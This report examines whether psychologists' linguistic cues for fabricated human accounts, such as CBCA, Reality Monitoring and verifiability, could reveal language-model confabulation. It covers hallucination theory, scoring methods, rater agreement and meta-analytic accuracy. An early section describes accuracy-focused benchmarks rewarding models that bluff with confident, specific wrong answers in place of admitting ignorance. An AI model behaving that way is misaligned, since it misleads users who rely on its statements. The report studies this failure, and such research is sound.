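# Can linguistic markers of human fabrication detect model confabulation?

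## What model confabulation is and what detecting it would mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text. When it states something false as fact, with no sign of doubt, researchers call the statement a hallucination or a confabulation. Since at least the early 1980s, psychologists have looked for features of people's accounts, such as sensory detail or an admitted gap in memory, that might distinguish reports of real experience from invented ones. The question is whether such features can also show that a model has made something up.

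A constructed example shows the difficulty. Someone asks a model when the lighthouse at Harrow Point, an imaginary place, went electric. The model answers:

> The Harrow Point light went electric in 1931, when engineers replaced its paraffin burner with a 500-watt lamp. Thomas Aldous, the last keeper, retired in 1958.

Suppose the station's records confirm both dates and the lamp, but give the last keeper's name as Edwin Marsh. Then the model has invented Thomas Aldous. The false name appears in the same sort of sentence as the true details and is no vaguer, so in this case a reader needs the records to detect the error.

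### How a model comes to state what it has no basis for

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. In post-training, they adjust it further so that it follows instructions and gives helpful answers. The model doesn't look anything up as it writes unless developers attach a search tool. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model predicts what would plausibly come next. "Thomas Aldous" is a plausible name for a lighthouse keeper whether or not it is the right one.

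It is tempting to blame mistakes in the training text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining pushes a model towards falsehoods even when the text contains none. Their proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Mix valid statements from the training distribution with an equal share of random errors, and use the model as a judge: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

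model's error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it passes and the probability those statements actually have. Pretraining tends to keep that gap small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never appears in the training text, no pattern identifies the right date, so the judge does badly and the model must err often. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

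The theorem predicts errors where the true and false statements have the same form, as with a date given as 4 January or 29 August. A detector that uses only the text therefore needs some further signal. It would work if, for example, models phrased their guesses differently from the facts they had learned well. Only experiments can show whether they do.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead. However, developers tend to compare models by accuracy, which gives an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini slightly beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy. But o4-mini answers nearly all the questions and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Why Language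 Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares models to students who bluff in written exams. It notes that a bluffing student tends to sound too sure and to give a precise answer, for instance an exact day in September when naming only the season would be safer. This is a problem for cues from psychology, several of which treat specific detail as a sign of truth.

### Lies, false memories and model confabulations

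People give false accounts too, sometimes because they want to mislead and sometimes because they misremember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a person lies by telling someone else something the speaker believes is false, intending the listener to believe it. The statement can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be there.

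*External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* adopts the psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition of lying, which also rests on belief. Vrij defines lying as a deliberate attempt, without warning, to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue. This is broader than the philosophers' definition, because a person can lie in this sense by withholding information, without stating anything. The fabricated account, the kind of lie that matters most for the psychological cues, is narrower than either definition. It is a person's deliberate report of an event that did not happen to them.

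A false memory is a sincere report of an event that did not happen or happened differently. The review *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* notes that inaccurate memories generally contain at least some truth. Fabricated accounts often do too. *Deception and Cognitive Load* describes a study of accounts of a driving exam, in which many participants later admitted that they had built their stories from memories of their own driving lessons. There is also growing evidence that lying affects what the liar later remembers, so a fabricated account may become a false memory.

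Model confabulation here means a false statement that a language model asserts as fact without signalling doubt. This definition depends only on the output. It does not require the model to have lived through an event or to contradict a belief, and it leaves open whether models have anything like beliefs. The invented keeper counts as confabulation because the model gives a wrong name without hedging.

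Falsity and intent to deceive can each occur without the other. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of a writer who calls the Colosseum an iconic ancient amphitheatre and then claims that their family owns a secret underground passage into it. The first statement is true, but the text is deceptive. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) gives the opposite example of a person who sincerely argues that the earth is flat, who is wrong but deceives nobody. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would flag the Colosseum text, including its true sentence, and pass the flat-earther's. It would also pass a model's invented keeper if the name was produced without intent to deceive.

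### Conflicting uses of the word

"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it refers to patients, often with brain damage, producing false memories without meaning to deceive. Some writers on AI prefer it to "hallucination" because it does not suggest that a model perceives things. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, collected definitions from the clinical and technical literature and found that researchers often treat the two words as interchangeable. They then added their own definition, an impulse to arrange the available information into a coherent story even when there is too little of it.

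The most consequential disagreement is over whether a confabulated answer must vary when the model is asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong, and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. The more recent *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation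 in Large Language Models* uses the term in the same way.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) nearly reverse this definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They call an error a confabulation when the model stays wrong, and expresses no doubt, under every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib case, which Farquhar's group counts as a model confabulation, is therefore a semantic illusion by their definition. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

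| How the model answers one question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Sense adopted here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different wrong answer each time, never with doubt | Confabulation | Confabulation | Each answer is a confabulation |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong without doubt | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Each wrong answer is a confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time, from a misconception in the training data | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Each answer is a confabulation |
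| Never right, and doubtful at least once | Confabulation if the answers vary arbitrarily | Expressed uncertainty | Only the answers without doubt are confabulations |

Both narrower definitions are useful because errors with different causes may need different remedies. But applying either one requires asking the model the same question several more times, and a person judging a text from its wording has only one sample. This report therefore uses the broader definition, which requires only the passage and a reliable source to check it against.

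"Hallucination" is an even looser term. It covers many kinds of false or unsupported output, including summaries that depart from the original document and miscounts of the letters in a word. Kim and colleagues audited papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published result on "hallucination detection" may therefore partly measure how well a method detects expressed uncertainty, which any reader can see. The word appears below only where a source uses it.

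### Three detection tasks

Research on suspect text pursues at least three aims, and a success at one of them says little about the others.

Telling true statements from false ones means comparing them with the facts. The labels come from records, reference answers or experts, and don't depend on the writer's state of mind.

Labeling a text honest or deceptive requires comparing what the writer asserts with what the writer believes. Researchers usually get these labels by instructing people to lie or by asking them afterwards what they think. They can also instruct a model to lie, but a model that follows the instruction is not confabulating, and its text may differ from confabulated text for that reason alone.

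Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a text doesn't tell us whether the text is accurate, because both can write true and false sentences.

Only the first task, carried out within the output of one model, shows whether a cue can reveal confabulation. If a test combined 100 true accounts by people with 100 false ones by a model, a detector that recognised only machine style would sort them perfectly. The same detector would do no better than chance on 200 answers from that model, half of them false. Mixing the output of two models can cause the same problem if one is more accurate and also has a recognisable style.

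### The measures

Psychologists report an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. A cue with a d of 0.5 is, on average, half a standard deviation more common in one group than in the other. Computer scientists report the AUC, or AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random false item above a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a cue's values follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56, a d of 0.5 to 0.64 and a d of 1 to 0.76. The groups therefore overlap a great deal even at a d of 0.5, which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. For comparison, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, had an average AUC of 0.79 at predicting wrong answers across 30 combinations of model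 and task.

Using a detector's score to flag items requires choosing a cut-off and flagging everything beyond it. Sensitivity is the share of false items that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of true items that it does not flag. Moving the cut-off to raise one generally lowers the other.

The base rate is the share of false items among all the items being judged. It depends on the material, not on the detector, and it can be low. *Deception and Cognitive Load* notes that people tell the truth in most everyday conversation, which makes the few deceptive messages hard to pick out.

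Published "hallucination rates" can be a poor guide to the base rate of confabulation in a model's answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, defines its rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test in late 2026, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. That gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, but only about 13% of the answers the model gave were wrong. The 13% figure is closer to a base rate for someone reading the model's answers, though it holds only for this test, from which Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

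## How an account is scored for signs of real experience

Before anyone can work out an effect size or an AUC for a cue, someone has to turn a text into a number. Psychologists have several procedures for doing this, and the procedures don't all reward the same things. Two constructed accounts of a bicycle puncture, each exactly 80 words long, make the differences easier to see. Account A imitates a report of something that happened to the narrator:

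> My back tyre went flat by the canal on Tuesday, no, Wednesday. I heard a hiss and then the rim was grinding on the gravel. I'd brought a pump but the valve snapped off in my hand. A woman with a wet spaniel said, "You'll want the shop under the bridge." A man there fixed it and I paid by card. I don't remember what he looked like, only the smell of rubber. I should have looked after that bike.

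Account B imitates an invention:

> On Monday 3 June I was cycling to work along Mill Lane when I got a puncture. It was about 8.15 and I was alone. I must have ridden over some glass, because the tyre was flat. I was annoyed, since I knew I would be late. I decided that walking would be quicker than waiting for help, so I locked the bike to a fence and walked to the office. After work I took it home and repaired it.

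Neither puncture happened, so the pair can't show whether a method works, only what it counts.

### Criteria-Based Content Analysis

Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) grew out of child sexual abuse cases in Sweden and Germany, where courts often had little evidence beyond the conflicting accounts of the child and the defendant. From the 1950s, psychologists who assessed such testimony collected features they thought marked a credible statement. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) describes how the German psychologists Max Steller and Günter Köhnken refined these into a list of 19 criteria, which they published in English in the late 1980s.

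The list rests on the Undeutsch hypothesis, named after the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch. As Amado, Arce and Fariña state it, accounts that come from memories of real experience differ in content and quality from fabricated ones. The hypothesis does not explain why. Iffland, Volz and Gubi-Kelm (2024), in *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods*, note that the criteria came from practical experience and the theory came afterwards. According to that theory, truthful witnesses draw on episodic memory, which holds particular events with their times, places and feelings. Liars have to build a story from semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, including scripts for how such events usually go. Their stories should therefore be more schematic and less individual.

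Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, sets out the criteria in Steller and Köhnken's five groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| General characteristics | 1. Logical structure; 2. Unstructured production (events out of order that still fit together); 3. Quantity of details |
| Specific contents | 4. Contextual embedding (links to other events or daily routine); 5. Descriptions of interactions with the perpetrator; 6. Reproduction of conversation; 7. Unexpected complications |
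| Peculiarities of content | 8. Unusual details; 9. Superfluous details; 10. Details the narrator reports accurately but misunderstands; 11. Related external associations (a different but related event with the same perpetrator); 12. The narrator's own mental state; 13. The perpetrator's mental state |
| Motivation-related contents | 14. Spontaneous corrections; 15. Admitted gaps in memory; 16. Doubts the narrator expresses about the account; 17. Self-deprecation; 18. Pardoning the perpetrator |
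| Offence-specific elements | 19. Details characteristic of the offence that are not common knowledge |

Vrij and colleagues call the first 13 criteria cognitive, because liars should find such material hard to invent. Criteria 14 to 18 are motivational, because a liar could easily say something like "I don't remember" but may avoid it for fear of sounding suspicious. According to Iffland and colleagues, the psychologists Renate Volbert and Max Steller later regrouped the list to separate ordinary autobiographical detail, such as conversations and feelings, from details that depart from the usual script. Liars may try to supply the first kind, but they are less likely to add a pointless detail or an odd complication.

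Raters work from a transcript. They may mark each criterion as absent or present, add a third grade for "strongly present", use a scale of up to ten points, or count every occurrence. As far as Vrij and colleagues know, nobody has examined whether this choice affects how well CBCA separates true accounts from false ones. Researchers usually add up the marks. Each criterion that is present counts as evidence that the account is true, but Hauch stresses that a missing criterion does not necessarily indicate a lie.

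Criteria 5, 11, 13, 18 and 19 cannot apply to the puncture accounts, because there is no perpetrator or offence. That leaves 14 criteria. Both accounts are coherent and fairly detailed. Account A also quotes someone's speech and includes a complication (the valve), a superfluous detail (the wet spaniel), a correction, a memory gap and some self-criticism. Account B ties the puncture to the narrator's journey to work and reports the narrator's thoughts and feelings, but it meets none of the other criteria.

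### Statement Validity Assessment

Psychologists who advise courts use CBCA as the third of four stages in Statement Validity Assessment (SVA). They first study the case file, then interview the witness, then apply CBCA to the transcript, and finally work through the Validity Checklist, a set of questions about other influences on the statement.

A poor interview produces a thin statement. According to Hauch, the witness should first give a free spoken report, preferably before telling the story to anyone else. The interviewer may follow up with open requests such as "please tell me more about it", but should avoid leading questions and yes-or-no questions. Older children tend to score higher on CBCA than younger ones, whether or not they are telling the truth. The expert also has to consider other explanations for the statement, such as coaching or suggestive questioning.

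The expert compares the statement with what this witness could be expected to produce about this event, given the witness's age, ability and way of telling stories. Iffland and colleagues call this the quality-competence comparison. No number of criteria counts as a pass. Hauch's example is a German rape trial in which two psychologists concluded that the complainant's statement probably did not come from real experience. According to press reports, one reason was that she described the alleged act in less detail than she generally used when telling a story. The court acquitted the defendant in 2011, but nobody established what had happened.

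In 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made SVA the standard procedure for experts in sexual abuse cases. SVA's last stage is still fairly subjective. Vrij and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which experts sometimes disagreed about how the checklist factors had affected children's statements. Much of the laboratory research leaves this stage out and compares CBCA totals between groups, giving each criterion equal weight, so these totals are much simpler than an SVA verdict.

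### Reality Monitoring

Reality Monitoring (RM) began as a theory of how people tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they imagined. The American psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed it in 1981. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Johnson recalls that people use general knowledge to make sense of what they see, which risks adding things that were never there, and that the puzzle was what usually keeps them from drifting into fabrication.

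Johnson and Raye proposed that memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory information (sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touch) and more contextual information about where things were and when they happened, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of "cognitive operations", the thinking that produced the memory. Vrij and colleagues give the example "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night". The speaker has inferred the coat from the weather and may not remember wearing it.

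Using this theory to detect lies requires two further assumptions. The first is that liars report events they have imagined, while honest people report events they have perceived. The second is that a stranger can detect this difference from the words alone. The first assumption is doubtful for many lies, because liars often change only part of a true story. Vrij and colleagues point out that even then, liars give fewer sensory and contextual details, which RM does not easily explain.

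*Sensory information in children's statements of sexual abuse* (Niveau, 2020) lists eight items that RM raters evaluate: clarity, perceptual information, spatial information, temporal information, affect, whether a reader could reconstruct the story, realism and cognitive operations. Only the last counts against the account. Many studies simply count the details of each type, which requires rules about what qualifies. Niveau's rules for sensory detail, drawn up for 96 children's statements, required a direct perception. "It stank" counted as a smell and "the light was bright" as a sight, but "the air was not nice" and "the house was big" did not qualify. Reported speech counted as a sound.

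By those rules, account A has five sensory details: the hiss, the grinding rim, the wet dog, the woman's remark and the smell of rubber. Account B has none. Each account has four spatial details, if "work" and "the office" count as one place. Account B has three temporal details to account A's two, and the only stated emotion. But it also has three cognitive operations, because the narrator infers that there was glass on the road, expects to be late and weighs walking against waiting. Account A has one, the closing thought about looking after the bike.

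RM is much easier to learn than CBCA. Vrij and colleagues report that trainees feel comfortable with RM coding after a few hours, whereas one recommended course in the full SVA procedure takes three weeks. RM coding also includes every sensory detail, while CBCA has no criterion for sensory detail as such.

### The verifiability approach

RM, like CBCA's cognitive criteria, treats missing detail as a sign that the narrator could not supply it. Liars may also hold detail back. In one experiment that Vrij and colleagues describe, all participants carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about its purpose. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so the liars could answer truthfully, yet they still gave fewer details than the truth-tellers. In a second experiment, liars had to leave out one part of a mission and report the rest truthfully. They gave fewer details about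 the true parts than truth-tellers did, and more of them said they had tried to keep their stories simple.

The verifiability approach is based on the idea that liars prefer details nobody can check. They know that specific detail makes a story more believable, but they also know that someone may look into it. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) gives the example of a burglary suspect, whose alibi is easier to check if she says she was on the number 25 bus than if she says she was alone in her kitchen. The original prediction was that liars would give fewer checkable details and more uncheckable ones than truth tellers, but later research has supported only the first half.

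A rater counts a detail as checkable if independent evidence could confirm it. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) lists activities that involved or were witnessed by an identified person, activities that someone photographed or filmed, and activities that left a digital or physical trace, such as a phone call or a receipt. The detail counts because the narrator has risked being checked, so the rater does not have to check it.

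In account A, the card payment clearly counts as a checkable detail, but the woman with the spaniel does not, because nobody could easily find her. Account B has no clearly checkable detail, since the narrator is alone and later mends the tyre without help. Both decisions are open to argument, because the man in the repair shop might remember the customer, and the office in account B might keep a record of when people arrive.

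### Scientific Content Analysis

Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) is a commercial method that police forces, military agencies and secret services use in many countries. Its users look for about a dozen features, though no official list exists. Some are supposed to indicate truth, such as a plain denial of the allegation. Others are supposed to indicate deceit, such as phrases like "later on" that skip over time, or a switch from "the car" to "the vehicle". SCAN has no stated theory and no total score, and agreement between its users is typically low. Supporters cite one field study with very good results, but Vrij and colleagues object that the researcher in most cases did not know whether the suspect was lying. Laboratory experiments, where the truth was known, have found no evidence that SCAN detects lies.

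### Scoring by computer

Hand scoring is slow, so researchers have looked for features that software can count. The standard tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which compares each word of a text with a dictionary and reports the percentage of words in each category. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) used 118 measures from the LIWC-22 version in *When lies are mostly truthful*. The memory category includes "remember" and "forget", and the cognition category includes "know", "think", "but" and "if".

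These categories only approximate what a human rater looks for. "I'd brought a pump but the valve snapped off" describes no reasoning, yet its "but" adds to the cognition score. If the dictionary lists "looked" as a visual word, account A would also score for two visual details, one from "I don't remember what he looked like", which reports the absence of a visual memory, and one from "looked after that bike".

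To measure checkable detail, researchers use named-entity recognition software, which labels the names, places, dates and amounts in a text. They then count the different entities instead of having a rater count checkable details. The software does not check whether an entity is real or whether anyone could confirm what the narrator did there. The invented lighthouse keeper Thomas Aldous would raise a text's score as much as a real keeper would.

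Loconte and colleagues combined these tools into a set of 26 features called DeCLaRatiVE stylometry. Its name comes from four theories of deception: distancing, cognitive load, Reality Monitoring and verifiability. According to the distancing theory, liars cope with the discomfort of lying by keeping themselves out of the story, so they say "I" less and "he" or "they" more. According to the cognitive load theory, lying takes mental effort, so liars make shorter and simpler statements.

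| Theory | Features |
|---|---|
| Cognitive load (6) | Numbers of sentences, words and syllables; syllables per word; two readability indices |
| Distancing (2) | Self-references; references to others |
| Reality Monitoring (5) | Perceptual details; contextual details; cognition words; a combined RM score; average concreteness of the words |
| Distancing or RM (9) | LIWC scores for analytic style, authenticity, overall tone, positive tone, negative tone, memory, and focus on the past, present and future |
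| Verifiability (4) | Different named entities for people, times, places and quantities |

The combined RM score follows the same logic as the hand count:

RM score = perceptual details + contextual details + emotion words − cognition words

Each term is a percentage of the words in the text. Perceptual details are the sum of LIWC's categories for attention, seeing, hearing and feeling, and contextual details are the sum of those for space, motion and time. To score concreteness, the software removes common function words and averages the published ratings of the remaining words.

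### Where the methods disagree

The table gives one set of scores for the two puncture accounts. The last three rows are hand counts of things that software would normally count. SCAN produces no total, so it has no row.

| Method | What counts | Account A | Account B | More like real experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBCA | Criteria present, out of 14 | 8 | 4 | A |
| Reality Monitoring | Sensory, spatial, temporal and affective details, minus cognitive operations | 11 − 1 = 10 | 8 − 3 = 5 | A |
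| Verifiability, by judgement | Details that someone could check | 1 | 0 | A |
| Verifiability, by named entities | Different names, dates, times and amounts | 2 | 3 | B |
| Distancing | Self-references as a share of words | 8.8% | 12.5% | B |
| Cognitive load | Words per sentence | 11.4 | 13.3 | B |

The two verifiability scores rank the accounts in opposite order. The entity count leaves out Account A's card payment because it contains no name or number, but includes both "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", although the narrator withdraws "Tuesday". A date, a time and a street add three entities to Account B's count, but the account mentions no witness or record that an investigator could use to place the narrator there.

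The same account scores higher under both CBCA and RM, but some sentences can raise an account's score under one method and lower it under the other. In account B, "I knew I would be late" raises the CBCA score as a description of the narrator's mental state and lowers the RM score as a cognitive operation. In account A, "I should have looked after that bike" counts as self-deprecation under CBCA, which is a sign of truth, but it can count as a thought under RM and lose a point. An account full of thoughts about what was happening could therefore score well under CBCA and badly under RM.

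Some scores also depend on how a rater interprets the criterion. Hauch describes contextual embedding as links between the event and other events or daily routines, which account A lacks. Vrij and colleagues describe the same criterion as mentioning where and when things happened, which would raise account A to nine. Detail counts vary even more, so a total of 20 details means little unless the reader knows which scheme produced it. The table counts "by the canal" as one spatial detail. The scheme in *The Model Sketch for Enhancing Lie Detection and Eliciting Information* would count two, because it scores "in" and "shops" separately in the phrase "in the shops". In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, "the thief sat at the rightmost table" counts as four details, while subjective remarks such as "he was ugly" count as none.

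Real lies can be harder to score than account B, because much of their content may be true. Loconte and Kleinberg asked people to describe an event truthfully and then rewrite the account with lies in it. One participant described a collision at an intersection. The false version, written to claim more money, kept the dog, the traffic and the other driver who ignored the stop sign, and added an injury to a passenger's leg. On average, participants marked about a third of the words in their deceptive accounts as lies. A score for the whole text therefore mixes credit for true details with credit for false ones.

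### Agreement between raters

If two raters give the same statement very different scores, those scores can't reliably separate truth from lies. Hauch combined 82 sets of results on agreement between trained CBCA raters who did not know which statements were true. The average correlation between raters ranged from 0.46 for "unstructured production" to 0.86 for "reproduction of conversation". This makes sense because quoted speech is easy to spot, while raters have to judge how much disorder makes a story unstructured. Agreement on the same criterion varied widely between studies. It tended to be higher for statements about real cases or personal life events than for those from laboratory experiments. More intensive training was associated with better agreement on ten criteria but worse agreement on four.

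Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Where studies reported its frequency, criterion 10, the accurate but misunderstood detail, appeared in only about 2% of statements. Two raters who each marked it at random in 2% of statements would agree 96% of the time, mostly because both had marked it absent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

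A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For criterion 10, percentage agreement averaged at least 80%, but the average kappa was only 0.42. A weakness of kappa is that it tends to be low for criteria that are very rare or very common.

CBCA totals can mislead as well. Hauch imagines one rater who finds criteria 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in a statement and another who finds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Both report a total of five without agreeing on any criterion. The high average correlation for totals, 0.90, is therefore weak evidence that raters find the same criteria in a text.

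Agreement between coders on RM-style details also depends on the type of detail. In *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, two coders with three hours' training counted details in interviews about people's plans. Their counts correlated at 0.92 for spatial details and 0.90 for specific times, such as "quarter past one", but at 0.68 for looser temporal words, such as "before" and "subsequently".

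Experts who make a full credibility assessment still disagree fairly often. In the 96 cases that Niveau studied, a psychologist and a psychiatrist first judged each statement separately and agreed on 78% of them. They then jointly judged 65% of the statements credible. If each had separately judged that same share credible, they would have agreed on 54% of the statements by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.5.

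Software avoids this problem because the same program and settings give the same count every time. But it repeats its mistakes just as consistently, as with the "but" in account A.

Length can raise a score too. Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020), in *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, wrote a harassment statement rich in CBCA criteria, then deleted criteria to make two poorer versions. They asked 300 people, nearly all students, to rate one version each on a short scale based on CBCA. The average scores, from the richest version to the poorest, were 19.9, 18.2 and 16.1 out of 25. However, the deletions also cut the statement from 992 words to 528 and then 297, so the raters may have been responding partly to length. CBCA scores usually contain no correction for length, which is why the two puncture accounts have the same number of words.

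Schemmel and colleagues also told some raters that the woman making the statement had a motive to lie, which did not significantly change their ratings of its content. But they cite an earlier experiment in which broader background information, favourable or unfavourable to the witness, shifted CBCA ratings by 0.83 standard deviations. Raters who know or suspect which accounts are false may therefore find fewer criteria in them.

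## How well the cues separate true from invented human accounts

*Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016) combined 56 studies in a meta-analysis of how well CBCA and RM separate true statements from fabricated ones. The average effect was g = 1.03, or about one standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.27. The two methods did about equally well.

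This is a very large effect for lie detection. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible cues to deception, few of them content criteria, and found a median effect size of only 0.10.

### From effect size to accuracy

A simple formula turns an effect size into the percentage of accounts that a rater would sort correctly. Suppose there are as many true accounts as false ones, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The best cut-off then lies halfway between the two averages, so each average is g/2 standard deviations away from it. The share of each group on the correct side of the cut-off is:

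accuracy = Φ(g/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. For g = 1.03, Φ(g/2) = Φ(0.515) ≈ 0.70, so the rater would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fits a 2005 review by Vrij, which put the error rate in laboratory studies of CBCA at about 30%.

The AUC for the same effect size is higher, at about 0.77, because comparing a true account with a false one is easier than judging a single account.

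### How far to trust the average

The 56 studies vary widely in design. In some laboratory studies, participants describe an event from their own past, either real or made up. Unless researchers check with someone else, such as a participant's parents, they rely on the participant to say which it is. In other laboratory studies, researchers stage an event. Some people take part, while others only read a description and then pretend they were there. Field studies use statements from real cases, where researchers have to infer the truth from the evidence.

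The results varied just as much. I², the estimated share of the variation between studies that sampling error can't explain, was 92%. The confidence interval gives a range for the average of all these studies, so it's a poor guide to what the next study will find. Oberlader and colleagues also cite studies in which familiarity with the kind of event affected CBCA scores more than whether the account was true, so a person who has been to hospital many times can presumably invent a convincing visit.

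Some of the variation came from how researchers decided whether an account was true. Effects were larger when they used all the CBCA criteria, and when they used a discriminant analysis instead of adding up the scores. A discriminant analysis looks for the weighting of the criteria that best separates true from invented accounts, and in a small sample that weighting may separate them only by chance.

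This probably happened in a Berlin study of childbirth. Fifteen women described giving birth, and fifteen others, who had not given birth, invented accounts after preparing for a week with medical brochures. A discriminant analysis of 18 criteria sorted all 30 accounts correctly, but nobody tested its weights on new accounts. The study's effect size in the meta-analysis was 3.66, the largest of any study. Averaging the effects of the individual criteria instead gives 0.85 or 1.22, depending on the calculation.

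The meta-analysis had also counted this study twice, as a book chapter and as an unpublished thesis. Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2019) removed the duplicate in a correction to *Validity of content-based techniques to distinguish true and fabricated statements*. This lowered the average effect from 1.03 to 0.98, or 69% accuracy. The odd finding that unpublished studies had larger effects than published ones also disappeared.

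A more serious worry is that studies with disappointing results may never reach a meta-analysis. If enough are missing, the average effect will be too high. In simulations with biased sets of studies, the standard methods reported a nonexistent effect up to 100% of the time. The doctoral thesis *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment* (Oberlader, 2019) extended the data to 71 studies and applied several methods that try to correct for this bias. The corrected estimates ranged from no effect to a large one.

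Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues then tested the correction methods in *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment* (2021). Only one performed well under conditions the team had set in advance. With that method, CBCA and RM distinguished true statements from fabricated ones, but results varied too much across studies to support a single figure. The team describes the effect as "moderate to large". By the usual convention, a moderate effect starts at 0.5 and a large one at 0.8, which correspond to 60% and 66% accuracy. The 70% figure is therefore credible but may be somewhat high. SCAN, the commercial method, failed to separate truth from lies in the same data.

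### Single cues

Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, combined 40 studies of RM and calculated a separate effect for each of its eight criteria, such as sensory detail. The effect for the total RM score was d = 0.54, less than half the 1.26 that Oberlader's team found for RM in 2016. Part of the gap may be because the 2016 figure includes raters' verdicts and discriminant analyses, while the 2021 figure comes from total scores.

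*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier meta-analyses that found an effect of 0.26 for single cues counted with dictionary software such as LIWC, and 0.49 for checkable details. The formula converts these to Φ(0.13), or 55%, and Φ(0.245), or 60%.

| Cue or score | Effect size | Accuracy with equal numbers of true and false accounts |
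|---|---|---|
| CBCA and RM together, corrected figure | 0.98 | 69% |
| Total RM score | 0.54 | 61% |
| RM: when things happened | 0.51 | 60% |
| Checkable details | 0.49 | 60% |
| RM: whether a reader could reconstruct the story | 0.44 | 59% |
| RM: realism | 0.42 | 58% |
| RM: clarity | 0.36 | 57% |
| RM: sensory detail | 0.36 | 57% |
| Single cues counted with software such as LIWC | 0.26 | 55% |
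| RM: where things were | 0.25 | 55% |
| RM: cognitive operations (more in imagined events) | 0.11 | 52% |
| RM: feelings | 0.02 | 50% |

Using sensory detail, the best-known RM cue, would improve accuracy over chance by only seven percentage points. Cognitive operations add almost nothing. Adults included more of them in accounts of imagined events, while children and adolescents included more in accounts of real ones. Gancedo and colleagues concluded that only information about time can be expected to differ in the same direction across settings. The other cues that worked on average may be reversed in some settings.

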